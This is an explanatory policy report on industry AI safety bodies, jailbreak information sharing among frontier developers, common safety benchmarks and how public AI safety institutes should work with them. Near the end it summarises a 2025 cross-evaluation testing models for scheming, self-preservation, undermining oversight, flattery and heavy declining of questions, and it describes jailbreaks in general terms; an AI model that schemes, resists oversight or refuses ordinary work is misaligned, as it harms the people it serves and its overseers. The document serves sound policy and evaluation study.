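# Company-led cooperation on AI safety and how public safety institutes should work with it

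## Company-led AI bodies and public safety institutes

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Policy writers call these companies frontier developers. Their models can write software and help with scientific research, and the same abilities could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Since 2023, governments have responded by founding public institutes, commonly known as AI safety institutes, that test advanced AI, research its risks and advise government. The companies have also founded industry bodies, which they fund or govern to do shared tasks such as exchanging warnings or writing standards.

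Company-led bodies and public safety institutes have reason to work with each other, but the relationship is awkward. Much of what an institute can learn about a new model comes from industry evidence, meaning test results, incident reports and risk assessments that AI companies produce, pay for or select. An institute needs this evidence to know much about the most advanced systems, but relying on it entirely would mean trusting the companies it is supposed to judge. That might lead to regulatory capture, in which a public body serves the industry it oversees instead of the public.

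### What a public institute does

The UK and the US announced the first institutes in November 2023, around a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that all three were technical bodies inside government, with a clear brief to work on the safety of advanced AI rather than AI in general, and without regulatory powers.

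Public safety institutes mainly evaluate models. Staff give a model tasks in areas such as hacking, chemistry or biology and record what it can do. Ideally they do this before the public can use the model, which is known as pre-deployment testing. A low score may mean that the model is weak, or only that the testers did not try very hard. Results therefore depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do, for instance with better instructions, extra software tools or more attempts. A model that saw the answers during training will look more capable than it is, so institutes want held-out tests, whose questions they keep from developers.

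Araujo and colleagues group three functions around evaluation. The first, research, covers testing methods and the basic science of making AI safe. The second, standards work, turns those methods into guidance for others. A recent example is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), an announcement of 24 November in which the US centre asked for public comment on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from an AI system's help. ("SI", discussed below, is the US government's new abbreviation for AI.) In the third function, cooperation, the institute acts as a go-between for governments, companies and researchers, at home and abroad.

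Critics were already making three complaints about this model in 2024, according to the same study. Some thought the institutes had specialised too much and neglected bias or national competitiveness. Others thought they duplicated the work of existing standards bodies. The third complaint, and the most important here, was that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might make them lose their impartiality.

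### Who has legal power

The UK institute began as a government taskforce in April 2023, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and took its current name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025. Araujo and colleagues put its funding at £100 million until 2030 and its research staff in the dozens. It is the best resourced of the early institutes, but they say it has no regulatory powers, so it can access unreleased models only if the companies agree.

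The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department, and it too works through voluntary agreements. Its brief covers only part of AI safety. According to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign adversaries' AI systems and represents US interests against foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome.

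The EU AI Office differs from the safety institutes because it helps to enforce a law, the AI Act, which is the EU's general law on AI. The Office is part of the European Commission. National authorities enforce the Act for most uses of AI, while the Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate models itself, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the makers. The Office also does much of what a safety institute does, through an AI safety unit and technical exchanges with its counterparts abroad. A European official who asks a developer for test results therefore has legal backing, whereas British and American officials rely on voluntary cooperation, though a company may find it unwise to refuse them.

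An international network links these bodies. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with nine countries and the EU as members. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare methods and run joint tests. The network has no legal power over companies or its own members.

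Some governments have chosen a different design from Britain's. Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre, and France included innovation alongside safety in its plans. The word "institute" is therefore a poor guide to what a body may do, and a body's name and duties can change independently.

On 3 June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of regulation imposed "under the guise of national security" and made the centre industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. The change affected the body's work as well as its name, since it acquired duties to help companies write voluntary standards and to secure US dominance of international ones.

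The second change looks like relabelling. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that at the end of September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". This order is probably why the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by 12 October, the date of a Reuters report in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. CAISSI's published duties repeat those of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI is the current name as of late November 2026, and documents from June 2025 until the autumn of 2026 use CAISI for the same office.

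### What companies have set up together

The Partnership on AI is the oldest of the industry bodies still operating. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in September 2016, seven years before the first public institute. Universities and campaign groups soon joined, and the founders promised outsiders as many board seats as the companies. Members work together to write voluntary guidance, for example on labelling AI-generated images and video. The equal board seats gave outsiders a say over the Partnership's documents but not over the companies' products. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020 because it did not see the Partnership changing how the member companies behaved.

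Later initiatives tend to have a narrower task, and the table sorts them by it.

| Task | Example | Founded | Who pays | Who votes | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging warnings | Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Member companies | Member companies, through the board | An agreement among members on sharing; no public duty to report |
| Writing tests and standards | Partnership on AI | 2016 | Companies and charitable foundations | A board of company and non-company members | Nothing; guidance is voluntary |
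| Writing tests and standards | MLCommons, a consortium that runs benchmarks | 2020 | Mainly member companies | Members and a board drawn largely from companies | Test rules, for those who choose to submit results |
| Writing tests and standards | Coalition for Secure AI | 2024 | Sponsoring companies | A board of sponsors | Nothing; guidance is voluntary |
| Funding research | AI Safety Fund | 2023 | Four frontier developers and philanthropists | The fund's managers, with expert advice | Grant terms, which bind the researchers |
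| Making joint pledges | White House voluntary commitments | 2023 | Each company bears its own costs | No vote; each company signs for itself | Nothing in law |
| Making joint pledges | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 2024 | Each company bears its own costs | No vote; each company signs for itself | Nothing in law |
| Making joint pledges | White House accord on "Super Intelligence" | 2026 | Each company bears its own costs | No vote; each company signs for itself | Nothing in law |

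Two of these eight initiatives date from before 2023 and six from July 2023 or later. The table is only a selection, so the exact ratio means little, but the timing fits the history. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within a year governments were asking the companies what they intended to do about risk. Governments convened all three sets of pledges, which are "company-led" only in the sense that the companies decide what to do about them afterwards.

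The newest pledge, an accord made in September 2026, may become more binding. Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, describes it as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended the White House meeting, along with Elon Musk of SpaceX and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The White House has since created a Super Intelligence Force to put the accord into practice. Its head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may allow the industry to establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Such an organisation is run by the industry and makes and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a public regulator. Enforcement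 is important because nothing in the table's last column is a penalty for shipping a dangerous model.

### What each side lacks

An institute cannot test a model without access to it. Frontier developers keep their unreleased models on their own computers, and running the largest of them takes more computing power than most institutes own. Institutes have even less access to information about training, because only the developer knows what data went into the model, which faults appeared along the way and what its engineers did about them.

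Companies cannot see classified intelligence about which states or groups are trying to misuse AI, and they lack the security clearances to test a model against real weapons knowledge. They also lack public legitimacy, because a company has an obvious interest in declaring its own product safe. A state body's agreement gives that claim credibility that the company cannot give it alone.

The US testing agreements in effect exchange access to companies' models for government expertise and classified testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* covers the first, signed by Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes what each side provides. The developers frequently supply versions of their models with safeguards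 reduced or removed. This matters because the public version of a model may refuse a question about nerve agents, and a refusal doesn't show testers what information the model could provide. The government provides specialists from several agencies and the means to test in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

US law already provides for exchanges like this through the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which a federal laboratory and a non-federal partner share staff, data or equipment. Companies also use outside evaluators, which are independent of both developers and government and which test models or audit safety practices. One example is METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete unaided. An outside evaluator can give a company some credibility, but it has no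 secret intelligence and needs the same consent from the company for access.

A developer in the US can release a model without CAISSI's approval, but CAISSI needs the developer's permission to examine a model before release. It does not need permission to examine a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. For example, CAISSI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The government therefore depends most on developers before release, when a warning would be most useful.

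Companies seem to want a capable counterpart. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the small US centre more money and support. The request may reflect public spirit or a wish for a friendly examiner.

### Why rivals cooperate at all

Companies that compete for the same customers and engineers have no obvious reason to help one another. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) give the standard explanation of why they might in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, so this case for cooperation among companies comes from inside one of them, but the reasoning is not flattering to the industry and readers can check it.

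Ordinarily, firms have reason to be careful because customers avoid unsafe products, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. Each of these pressures works less well for AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and often neither the developer nor a regulator can measure it reliably. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay, which limits how much the threat of a lawsuit can deter the company.

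Competition makes things worse because testing takes time and money. If the first company to release a new kind of system gains a lasting lead, a company that cuts its testing gains on its rivals, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. Once all have done so, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but every product is more dangerous. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, yet each expects to gain by holding back. Askell and colleagues use "cooperate" narrowly, to mean that each company maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety. Companies can still compete over everything else.

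Two hypothetical companies, A and B, illustrate the mechanism. Each chooses whether to test a new model properly or ship it untested. The numbers are invented and represent how good the result is for each company, with A's listed first.

| | B tests | B ships untested |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A ships untested** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by shipping untested. If B ships untested, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by shipping untested. A therefore does better by shipping untested whatever B does, and the same is true for B because the game is symmetrical. Both ship untested and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested.

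Now suppose a company that ships without testing faces an expected penalty of 2, whether from a fine, a lawsuit or lost customers. If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 2, down from 4, by shipping untested. If B ships untested, A gets 1 by testing and 0, down from 2, by shipping untested. Testing is now the better choice for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both companies therefore test and get 3 each, and neither incurs the penalty.

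Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to numbers in the table:

- **High trust:** each company thinks it more probable that the other will cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** mutual cooperation is worth more (the 3).
- **Low exposure:** a company that cooperates alone loses less (the 1 is higher).
- **Low advantage:** a company that defects alone gains less (the 4 is lower).
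- **Shared downside:** mutual defection is worse for both (the 2 is lower).

A's trust in B can be expressed as *p*, A's estimate of the probability that B will test. In the original game, testing gives A an expected payoff of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and shipping untested gives 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Shipping untested is better by exactly 1 for every value of *p*, so even complete confidence in B would not persuade a purely self-interested A to test.

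Trust starts to matter once the gain from defecting alone has shrunk. If customers are wary of untested products, so that a lone defector gets 2.5 instead of 4, shipping yields 2 + 0.5*p*, and testing is better whenever *p* is above two thirds. Meetings, shared test results and public promises can then change the outcome, because they give each company reason to think the other is more likely to test. The industry bodies in the earlier table can offer roughly this. They can also lower exposure, since a safety method that one company shares costs the others less to adopt. Most of them can do little to reduce the advantage of defecting, beyond making it embarrassing to break a pledge.

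A penalty's effect depends on its size and the chance that it will be imposed. In the first game, any expected penalty above 1 is enough to deter shipping untested. A fine of 8 with a one-in-four chance of being imposed has an expected value of 2, so it works. If the chance falls to one in ten, the expected value is 0.8, and shipping untested is again the better choice for a company. An institute that cannot fine anyone may still affect the result if its tests make customers, courts or a regulator more likely to find out that a company shipped untested.

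Repetition also helps, because companies release models year after year and each can answer a rival's defection with its own. In the example, suppose both companies start by testing, and each threatens to stop testing for good if the other ships an untested model. The threat is enough to keep both testing if each values the next round at least half as much as the present one. It fails if nobody notices the defection, and it weakens if AI advances so fast that one round might decide the contest. Askell and colleagues allow for this and acknowledge that their analysis simplifies in other ways, since real companies cooperate by degrees, may neglect safety unintentionally, and often cannot tell whether a rival has kept its word. They also concede that being first may not bring much advantage in AI, in which case companies would have much less reason to race.

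The table also has a limitation that matters for public institutes, which is that it counts only the companies' payoffs and leaves out the public's. Two developers could get 3 each by agreeing on a demanding test or on an easy one that both were sure to pass, and the agreement on the easy test would be easier to keep. Antitrust law exists because firms that cooperate sometimes do so at their customers' expense. An outsider can tell a demanding test from an easy one only with models, methods and staff that the companies do not control.

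## How companies share warnings about threats and flaws

A developer that finds a way around its own model's safeguards may have found one that also works on its rivals' models. Warning those rivals takes little effort and could prevent harm, but it also reveals a flaw in the developer's own product. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which six large companies exchange such warnings, tries to reduce the risk to the company that gives one.

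### Who runs the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, with a mandate to set up secure channels for sharing safety information among companies, governments and other interested parties. Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) lists these six companies as its members. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is not a member.

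To join the Forum originally, an applicant had to develop and deploy frontier models, show commitment to their safety, take part in joint projects and be willing to share research (Campus Technology, 2023). The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a company somewhat behind the leaders can join. A public institute could not join on these terms because it doesn't build models.

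Member fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, and an operating board of its members' representatives oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission* page. It is a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for trade associations and business leagues. The Forum says it does not lobby, but it publishes recommendations on how governments should design reporting rules.

The founders also promised an advisory board with members from a range of backgrounds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* page. The promise was still on the Forum's *Our mission* page in 2024 but was gone by September 2026. The structure the Forum now describes gives nobody outside the member companies a formal say.

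### What the 2025 agreement covers

On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share certain kinds of information. The companies' experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary and covers three categories:

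- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. One example is a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might pass on the network addresses of a group that is trying to steal a model's files.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale. A member might warn that its newest model gives useful help with making a biological weapon, or can carry out a cyberattack with little human guidance.

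These categories leave out most of what goes wrong with AI products, such as biased decisions or bad medical advice. The Forum argues that a narrow, well-defined list brings together teams working on the same problem, and that they are more likely to keep taking part if they receive only what they can use.

### The path of one report

Suppose staff at a member company, A, find a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. They suspect it works on other companies' models too.

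An outside researcher might find the same flaw before A's own testers do, and would then have trouble reporting it. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research training programme, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), they write that OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons. Participants must sign confidentiality agreements that stop them from telling anyone else, including governments and other developers, without the company's consent. If the researcher has signed such an agreement with A, then A decides whether anyone else gets the warning. Barton-Cooper also says that in October 2025 he emailed xAI a jailbreak with evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

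A also decides what to submit. Members can share "artifacts" as well as descriptions, so a report might contain the actual prompts. Readers cannot tell from the Forum's public accounts whether there is a deadline or a standard form, whether A must disclose how long it has known about the flaw, or whether the Forum's staff check the report.

Only member companies can receive reports shared under the agreement. Before that, the Forum tried a simpler arrangement, in which it alerted researchers at other companies to jailbreaks Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's reports on misuse. The exchange now connects the teams who build fixes. It is not public whether every member sees every report or the reporting company can choose the recipients.

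Suppose company B receives the report. B may use it only for purposes in the Frontier Model Forum's nine categories, which include strengthening safeguards, writing safety tests and training models to close known gaps. Telling a public authority is not on the list. On this description, B could repair its own model but apparently could not take A's report to a public institute unless A agreed. The Forum does not say in these accounts what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

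Competition law also limits what A can send. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission advised that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by cooperating on cybersecurity. The advice excepted information that reveals business details or could affect prices, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Sharing a jailbreak prompt is probably fine. A warning about what A's next model can do is more sensitive, because rivals would also learn from it what A is about to sell. The Forum says its legal arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it doesn't explain how in its public accounts.

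The exchange had no channel to governments as of May 2026. In February the Forum said it planned to build such channels "as needed", and in May it was still exploring them, almost three years after the founders made sharing with governments part of its mandate. The Trump administration proposed a federal alternative in July 2025, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center through which companies could warn each other and the government. In February 2026 a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency said there was no timeline for setting it up, according to an FDD report that April.

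The public learns even less. Companies have a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak, because publishing it would help attackers until every affected company had fixed the flaw. Publishing the number of jailbreaks that members have shared would not carry that risk.

### What the Forum says its members shared

Members have used the exchange for all three categories, according to the Frontier Model Forum's progress update of 16 February 2026, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says members shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this helped them make their models safer. It also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, questions that either a legitimate scientist or an attacker might ask. In May the Forum claimed "concrete safety and security improvements"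 across member companies.

Outsiders cannot check any of this. The update does not include how many reports members made, which companies made them, how long they waited or how many reports led to a fix. Six companies could have published the same update whether each had shared two jailbreaks or two thousand. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the overview page for the exchange, lists only the 2025 announcement, the progress update and the May brief, all of which are the Forum's accounts of its own work.

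The claims may well be true, since a company that receives a new jailbreak from another member can test its own model against it the same day. But a public institute cannot treat the update as evidence that the exchange works well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the exchange and have asked for figures on how much members use it, and simple counts would give attackers almost no useful information.

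### Copied models

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that Forum members OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum for a purpose with more obvious commercial value, sharing information to detect Chinese companies that copy their models (*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, carried in Hindustan Times).

The copying works through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. The student gains much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Developers routinely distill their own models. Distillation is called "adversarial" when an outsider does it without permission, usually by sending the model large numbers of questions in breach of the teacher's terms of service. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of this, and The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized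 Chinese model copying* names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources for its report of the joint effort. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. This evidence is weaker than some accounts suggest. FDD, for example, describes an announcement by the three companies, with plans to report publicly on Chinese copying. It is unclear whether the companies are acting under the 2025 agreement. The agreement's "threats" category might cover copying, since a copier uses a model in ways its owner has forbidden.

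Safety is a valid reason for the effort. A copy may have the teacher's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, and many Chinese developers release their models with open weights, which nobody can withdraw once they are out. But the commercial motive looks stronger. US officials have reportedly estimated the loss from copying at billions of dollars a year in profits. Terms of service also forbid copying whether or not the copied ability is dangerous. A rival that copies a model's skill at summarising contracts, for example, takes customers from the teacher's owner without endangering anybody.

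The mixed motives also create a legal problem. Companies might share data about users or figures they use to set prices, and FDD thinks this could expose them to prosecution. Antitrust authorities also tend to be suspicious when market leaders cooperate against a cheaper competitor. A public institute could help separate the two motives by testing suspected copies for dangerous abilities, though it would need the American companies' records to establish that they were copies.

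### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum argues in its May brief that governments and companies often confuse three activities. The table applies the brief's distinctions to the nerve agent jailbreak.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, ideally before any harm | After an event that meets a set definition | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
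| Who is involved | Companies, researchers and governments, all telling one another | A company, which notifies an authority | The company's own teams, those affected and outside specialists |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Public oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |
| Example | A sends the prompts to rival developers | A notifies a regulator that someone used the jailbreak in an attempted attack | A blocks the prompts and closes the attacker's account |

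Reporting to regulators is usually a legal duty, and the Forum worries most that this duty will discourage voluntary sharing. If a company that tells its rivals about a flaw must then also report it to a regulator, the company will tell them about fewer flaws. The Forum also wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident, written with help from the companies that must report, and deadlines that leave time for analysis. Companies would report near misses through voluntary channels.

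All of these recommendations would benefit the companies that fund the Forum, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make them wrong. The argument about deterrence is strongest against a rule under which sharing itself triggers a duty to report, and much weaker against a rule that applies to the incident. If the law requires A to report an attempted attack, A has that duty whether or not it tells its rivals, so staying silent would only improve its chance of hiding a breach of the law. The proposal on near misses also has a drawback, since near misses would often give an institute its earliest warning and the Forum's own voluntary channel does not yet reach governments.

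Besides reporting rules, companies have reason to fear that the government will restrict a model once it learns of a flaw, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a Forum member and major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Amazon took the finding to US officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies also called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone until 1 July.

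The parties disagree about whether the flaw justified the shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that much weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities and that the technique exposed no ability unique to the company's strongest models. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had brought the shutdown on itself by dismissing the problem as isolated. Amazon may have been testing the model on its own initiative or at the White House's request, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

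The case gives Forum members a reason to be careful about what they put into the exchange. A rival's phone call to the government was followed within about a day by the loss of a major product, and no reporting law was involved. Neither Axios nor Anthropic mentions the exchange, so the case is not evidence that it failed. The Forum publishes no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether members have shared less since then.

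### How much access a public institute should have

If an institute has no access, as was the case in May 2026, it does not discourage companies from sharing with each other. It also stays free to publish whatever it discovers, because it has accepted no confidentiality terms. But it learns of a flaw only if its own staff find it, a company chooses to report it, or someone exploits it. Some companies do tell governments directly. After the Fable 5 case, Anthropic promised to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks and to take part in a federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. That helps one government with one company's models, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant.

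Regular summaries would give an institute an idea of the overall problem if they included the number of reports in each category, how many companies each flaw affected, how long repairs took and which flaws remained open. The institute could then direct its testing at areas where reports were rising. Companies would have little reason to withhold technical details from one another, because the details would stay among them. But they might hold back embarrassing cases if the totals made them look bad, and an institute that saw only totals would struggle to detect this.

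Full participation would give the institute the raw reports. Its staff could try A's jailbreak on every model they had access to, including those of companies outside the Forum, and could notice which members never contributed. In return, the institute would probably have to accept the same limits on use as everyone else, so it might know of a dangerous flaw and be unable to warn anybody.

Full participation by an institute would also do the most to discourage companies from sharing, and they would probably stop sharing early or uncertain findings first. How much it discouraged them would depend on the government behind the institute. The European Commission can fine developers, so they would have good reason to be careful about what they said in front of the EU AI Office's staff. The US centre has no such power, but the officials who restricted Fable 5 belonged to the same government, so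 a promise of leniency from the centre would mean little to a company unless it also bound those officials.

For now, summaries look like the best default, but members should send full reports of the most serious flaws to the institute at once. That requires an agreed measure of seriousness. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum has proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. It resembles the scale that security specialists use for ordinary software flaws. Companies have a reason to grade their own flaws leniently, so the institute would need the right to regrade a sample of the lower-rated reports.

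## How companies write common tests and standards

The Frontier Model Forum's proposed rating system for jailbreaks would let companies agree on how serious a flaw is. Common safety tests are meant to produce similar agreement about whole models. Without them, each developer tests its models in its own way, and an official who hears two companies call their models safe can't tell whether they mean the same thing. A common test makes those claims comparable, but it also gives the people who write it some control over which models pass, and many of them work for AI companies.

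### From a safety claim to a standard

A company can gain something at each stage of turning a safety claim into a common standard. Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot will not help anyone plan a violent crime. Before anyone can hold other companies to the same claim, somebody has to choose the risk, write a test for it, set the pass mark, decide who runs the test and set the consequences of failing.

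The choice of which risks to test for probably matters most, because a harm left off the list never gets a test. In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* separated standards for frontier models, for which Google wants a new regulatory organisation, from jobs, children, copyright and privacy. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google treats the second group as familiar enough to leave largely to existing law, and so helps to decide what lawmakers regard as an AI problem. Google may be right that biological weapons need a specialist body and copyright does not, but strict copyright rules would cost it a lot of money, far more than strict rules about biological weapons.

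A test can be too easy even if nobody cheated, because developers will tend to contribute questions that their staff have already thought about and probably trained their models to handle.

Pass marks are sometimes missing altogether. In July 2026, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which set out how the companies will manage serious risks. It found that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Without a numerical threshold, a company can see its results before deciding whether they are acceptable.

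The last two decisions determine how much anyone should trust a pass. A company that runs its own test can repeat it until the score improves and publish only the last attempt, and a failure is unlikely to delay a release if failing carries no penalty.

The procedure for setting formal international standards addresses some of these problems. Recognised bodies approve the standards after the interested parties reach consensus, then review them every few years, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025). That is slow for a field in which leading developers release several models a year. The best practical argument for letting companies write the first version is that they can do it faster, since they know what the next models will be able to do and can start at once.

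### AILuminate

MLCommons, a consortium that runs benchmarks, launched AILuminate in December 2024 to grade how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. Engineers from Google, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm developed it with academics from Stanford, Columbia and other universities, and people from civil society groups. Some of these companies make models that AILuminate grades.

The group chose twelve hazards, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide, hate speech, defamation, breaches of privacy and weapons of mass destruction. All twelve concern what a model tells a user. The list suits a bank choosing a chatbot for its website, but it leaves out abilities that worry public institutes more, such as breaking into a computer network without human help.

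For the first version, the group wrote about 24,000 prompts and kept half of them secret as a held-out test. Other AI models judge whether each answer breaks AILuminate's rules, because paying people to read 12,000 answers from every chatbot would be slow and expensive. The judging models make some mistakes. The first version also sent each prompt as a single message, whereas someone who wants help with a crime may rephrase the request many times.

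AILuminate sets most of its grades by comparison with a reference score, which comes from smaller models that were available when the group built the test. The right-hand column below assumes, for illustration, a reference score of 2% of answers breaking the rules.

| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules | With a 2% reference |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% |
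| Very Good | Less than half the reference's share | Less than 1% |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference's share | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | Between one and a half and three times the reference's share | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than three times the reference's share | More than 6% |

In this example, a model could give 350 bad answers to the 12,000 secret prompts and still earn a Good. The grade means that the model is about as safe as others of its time, so a buyer can't conclude from it that the model is safe enough for a particular use. If the reference models were unsafe, an equally unsafe model would still earn a Good. Only the top grade has a fixed limit, and no model earned that grade in the results MLCommons published at the launch.

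Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a rating of Very Good in those results, and GPT-4o earned Good. Two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE, also earned Very Good, while OLMo, an open research model from the Allen Institute for AI, earned Poor. So a developer could release its model's weights and still do well, at least on a test of this kind.

MLCommons runs the official test itself, using the secret prompts, so companies have the least influence over how the test is run and the most over the choice of hazards and the reference. The only consequences of a bad grade are embarrassment and perhaps a lost customer.

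The Appia Foundation writes assessment specifications, which tell an assessor what to examine and what evidence to accept. Company influence is harder to notice in these than in a benchmark because there may be no score to argue about. For example, a specification might require a developer to "test for dangerous capabilities before release". If it accepts the developer's own summary as evidence, the assessor only checks paperwork. If it requires the assessor to rerun a sample of the tests, the developer has to provide access to the model and may fail. The two versions might differ by one sentence, and companies that expect to be assessed have a strong interest in which one is adopted. A public institute should first check what evidence a specification accepts.

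### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each gave the other access through its API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests to a model, and relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the tests.

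In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models did well at following the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but less well than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more errors. Results on scheming, where a model deceives in pursuit of a goal, were mixed for both companies' models.

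Anthropic mostly tested models in simulated situations where they could act over many steps. It looked for flattery, cooperation with a user's harmful plans, and attempts by the model to preserve itself or undermine oversight. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help simulated users with requests about drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, but o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models.

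The most credible of these findings are those that reflected badly on the company reporting them. Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise o3, and OpenAI had none to report that its reasoning models made more factual errors than Claude. Findings that favoured the tester need more caution, because each company had developed its tests on its own models and knew how to operate those models better than its competitor's. The percentages also depend on what a tester counts as a failure, since a model that declines 70% of questions makes few mistakes but may be of little use.

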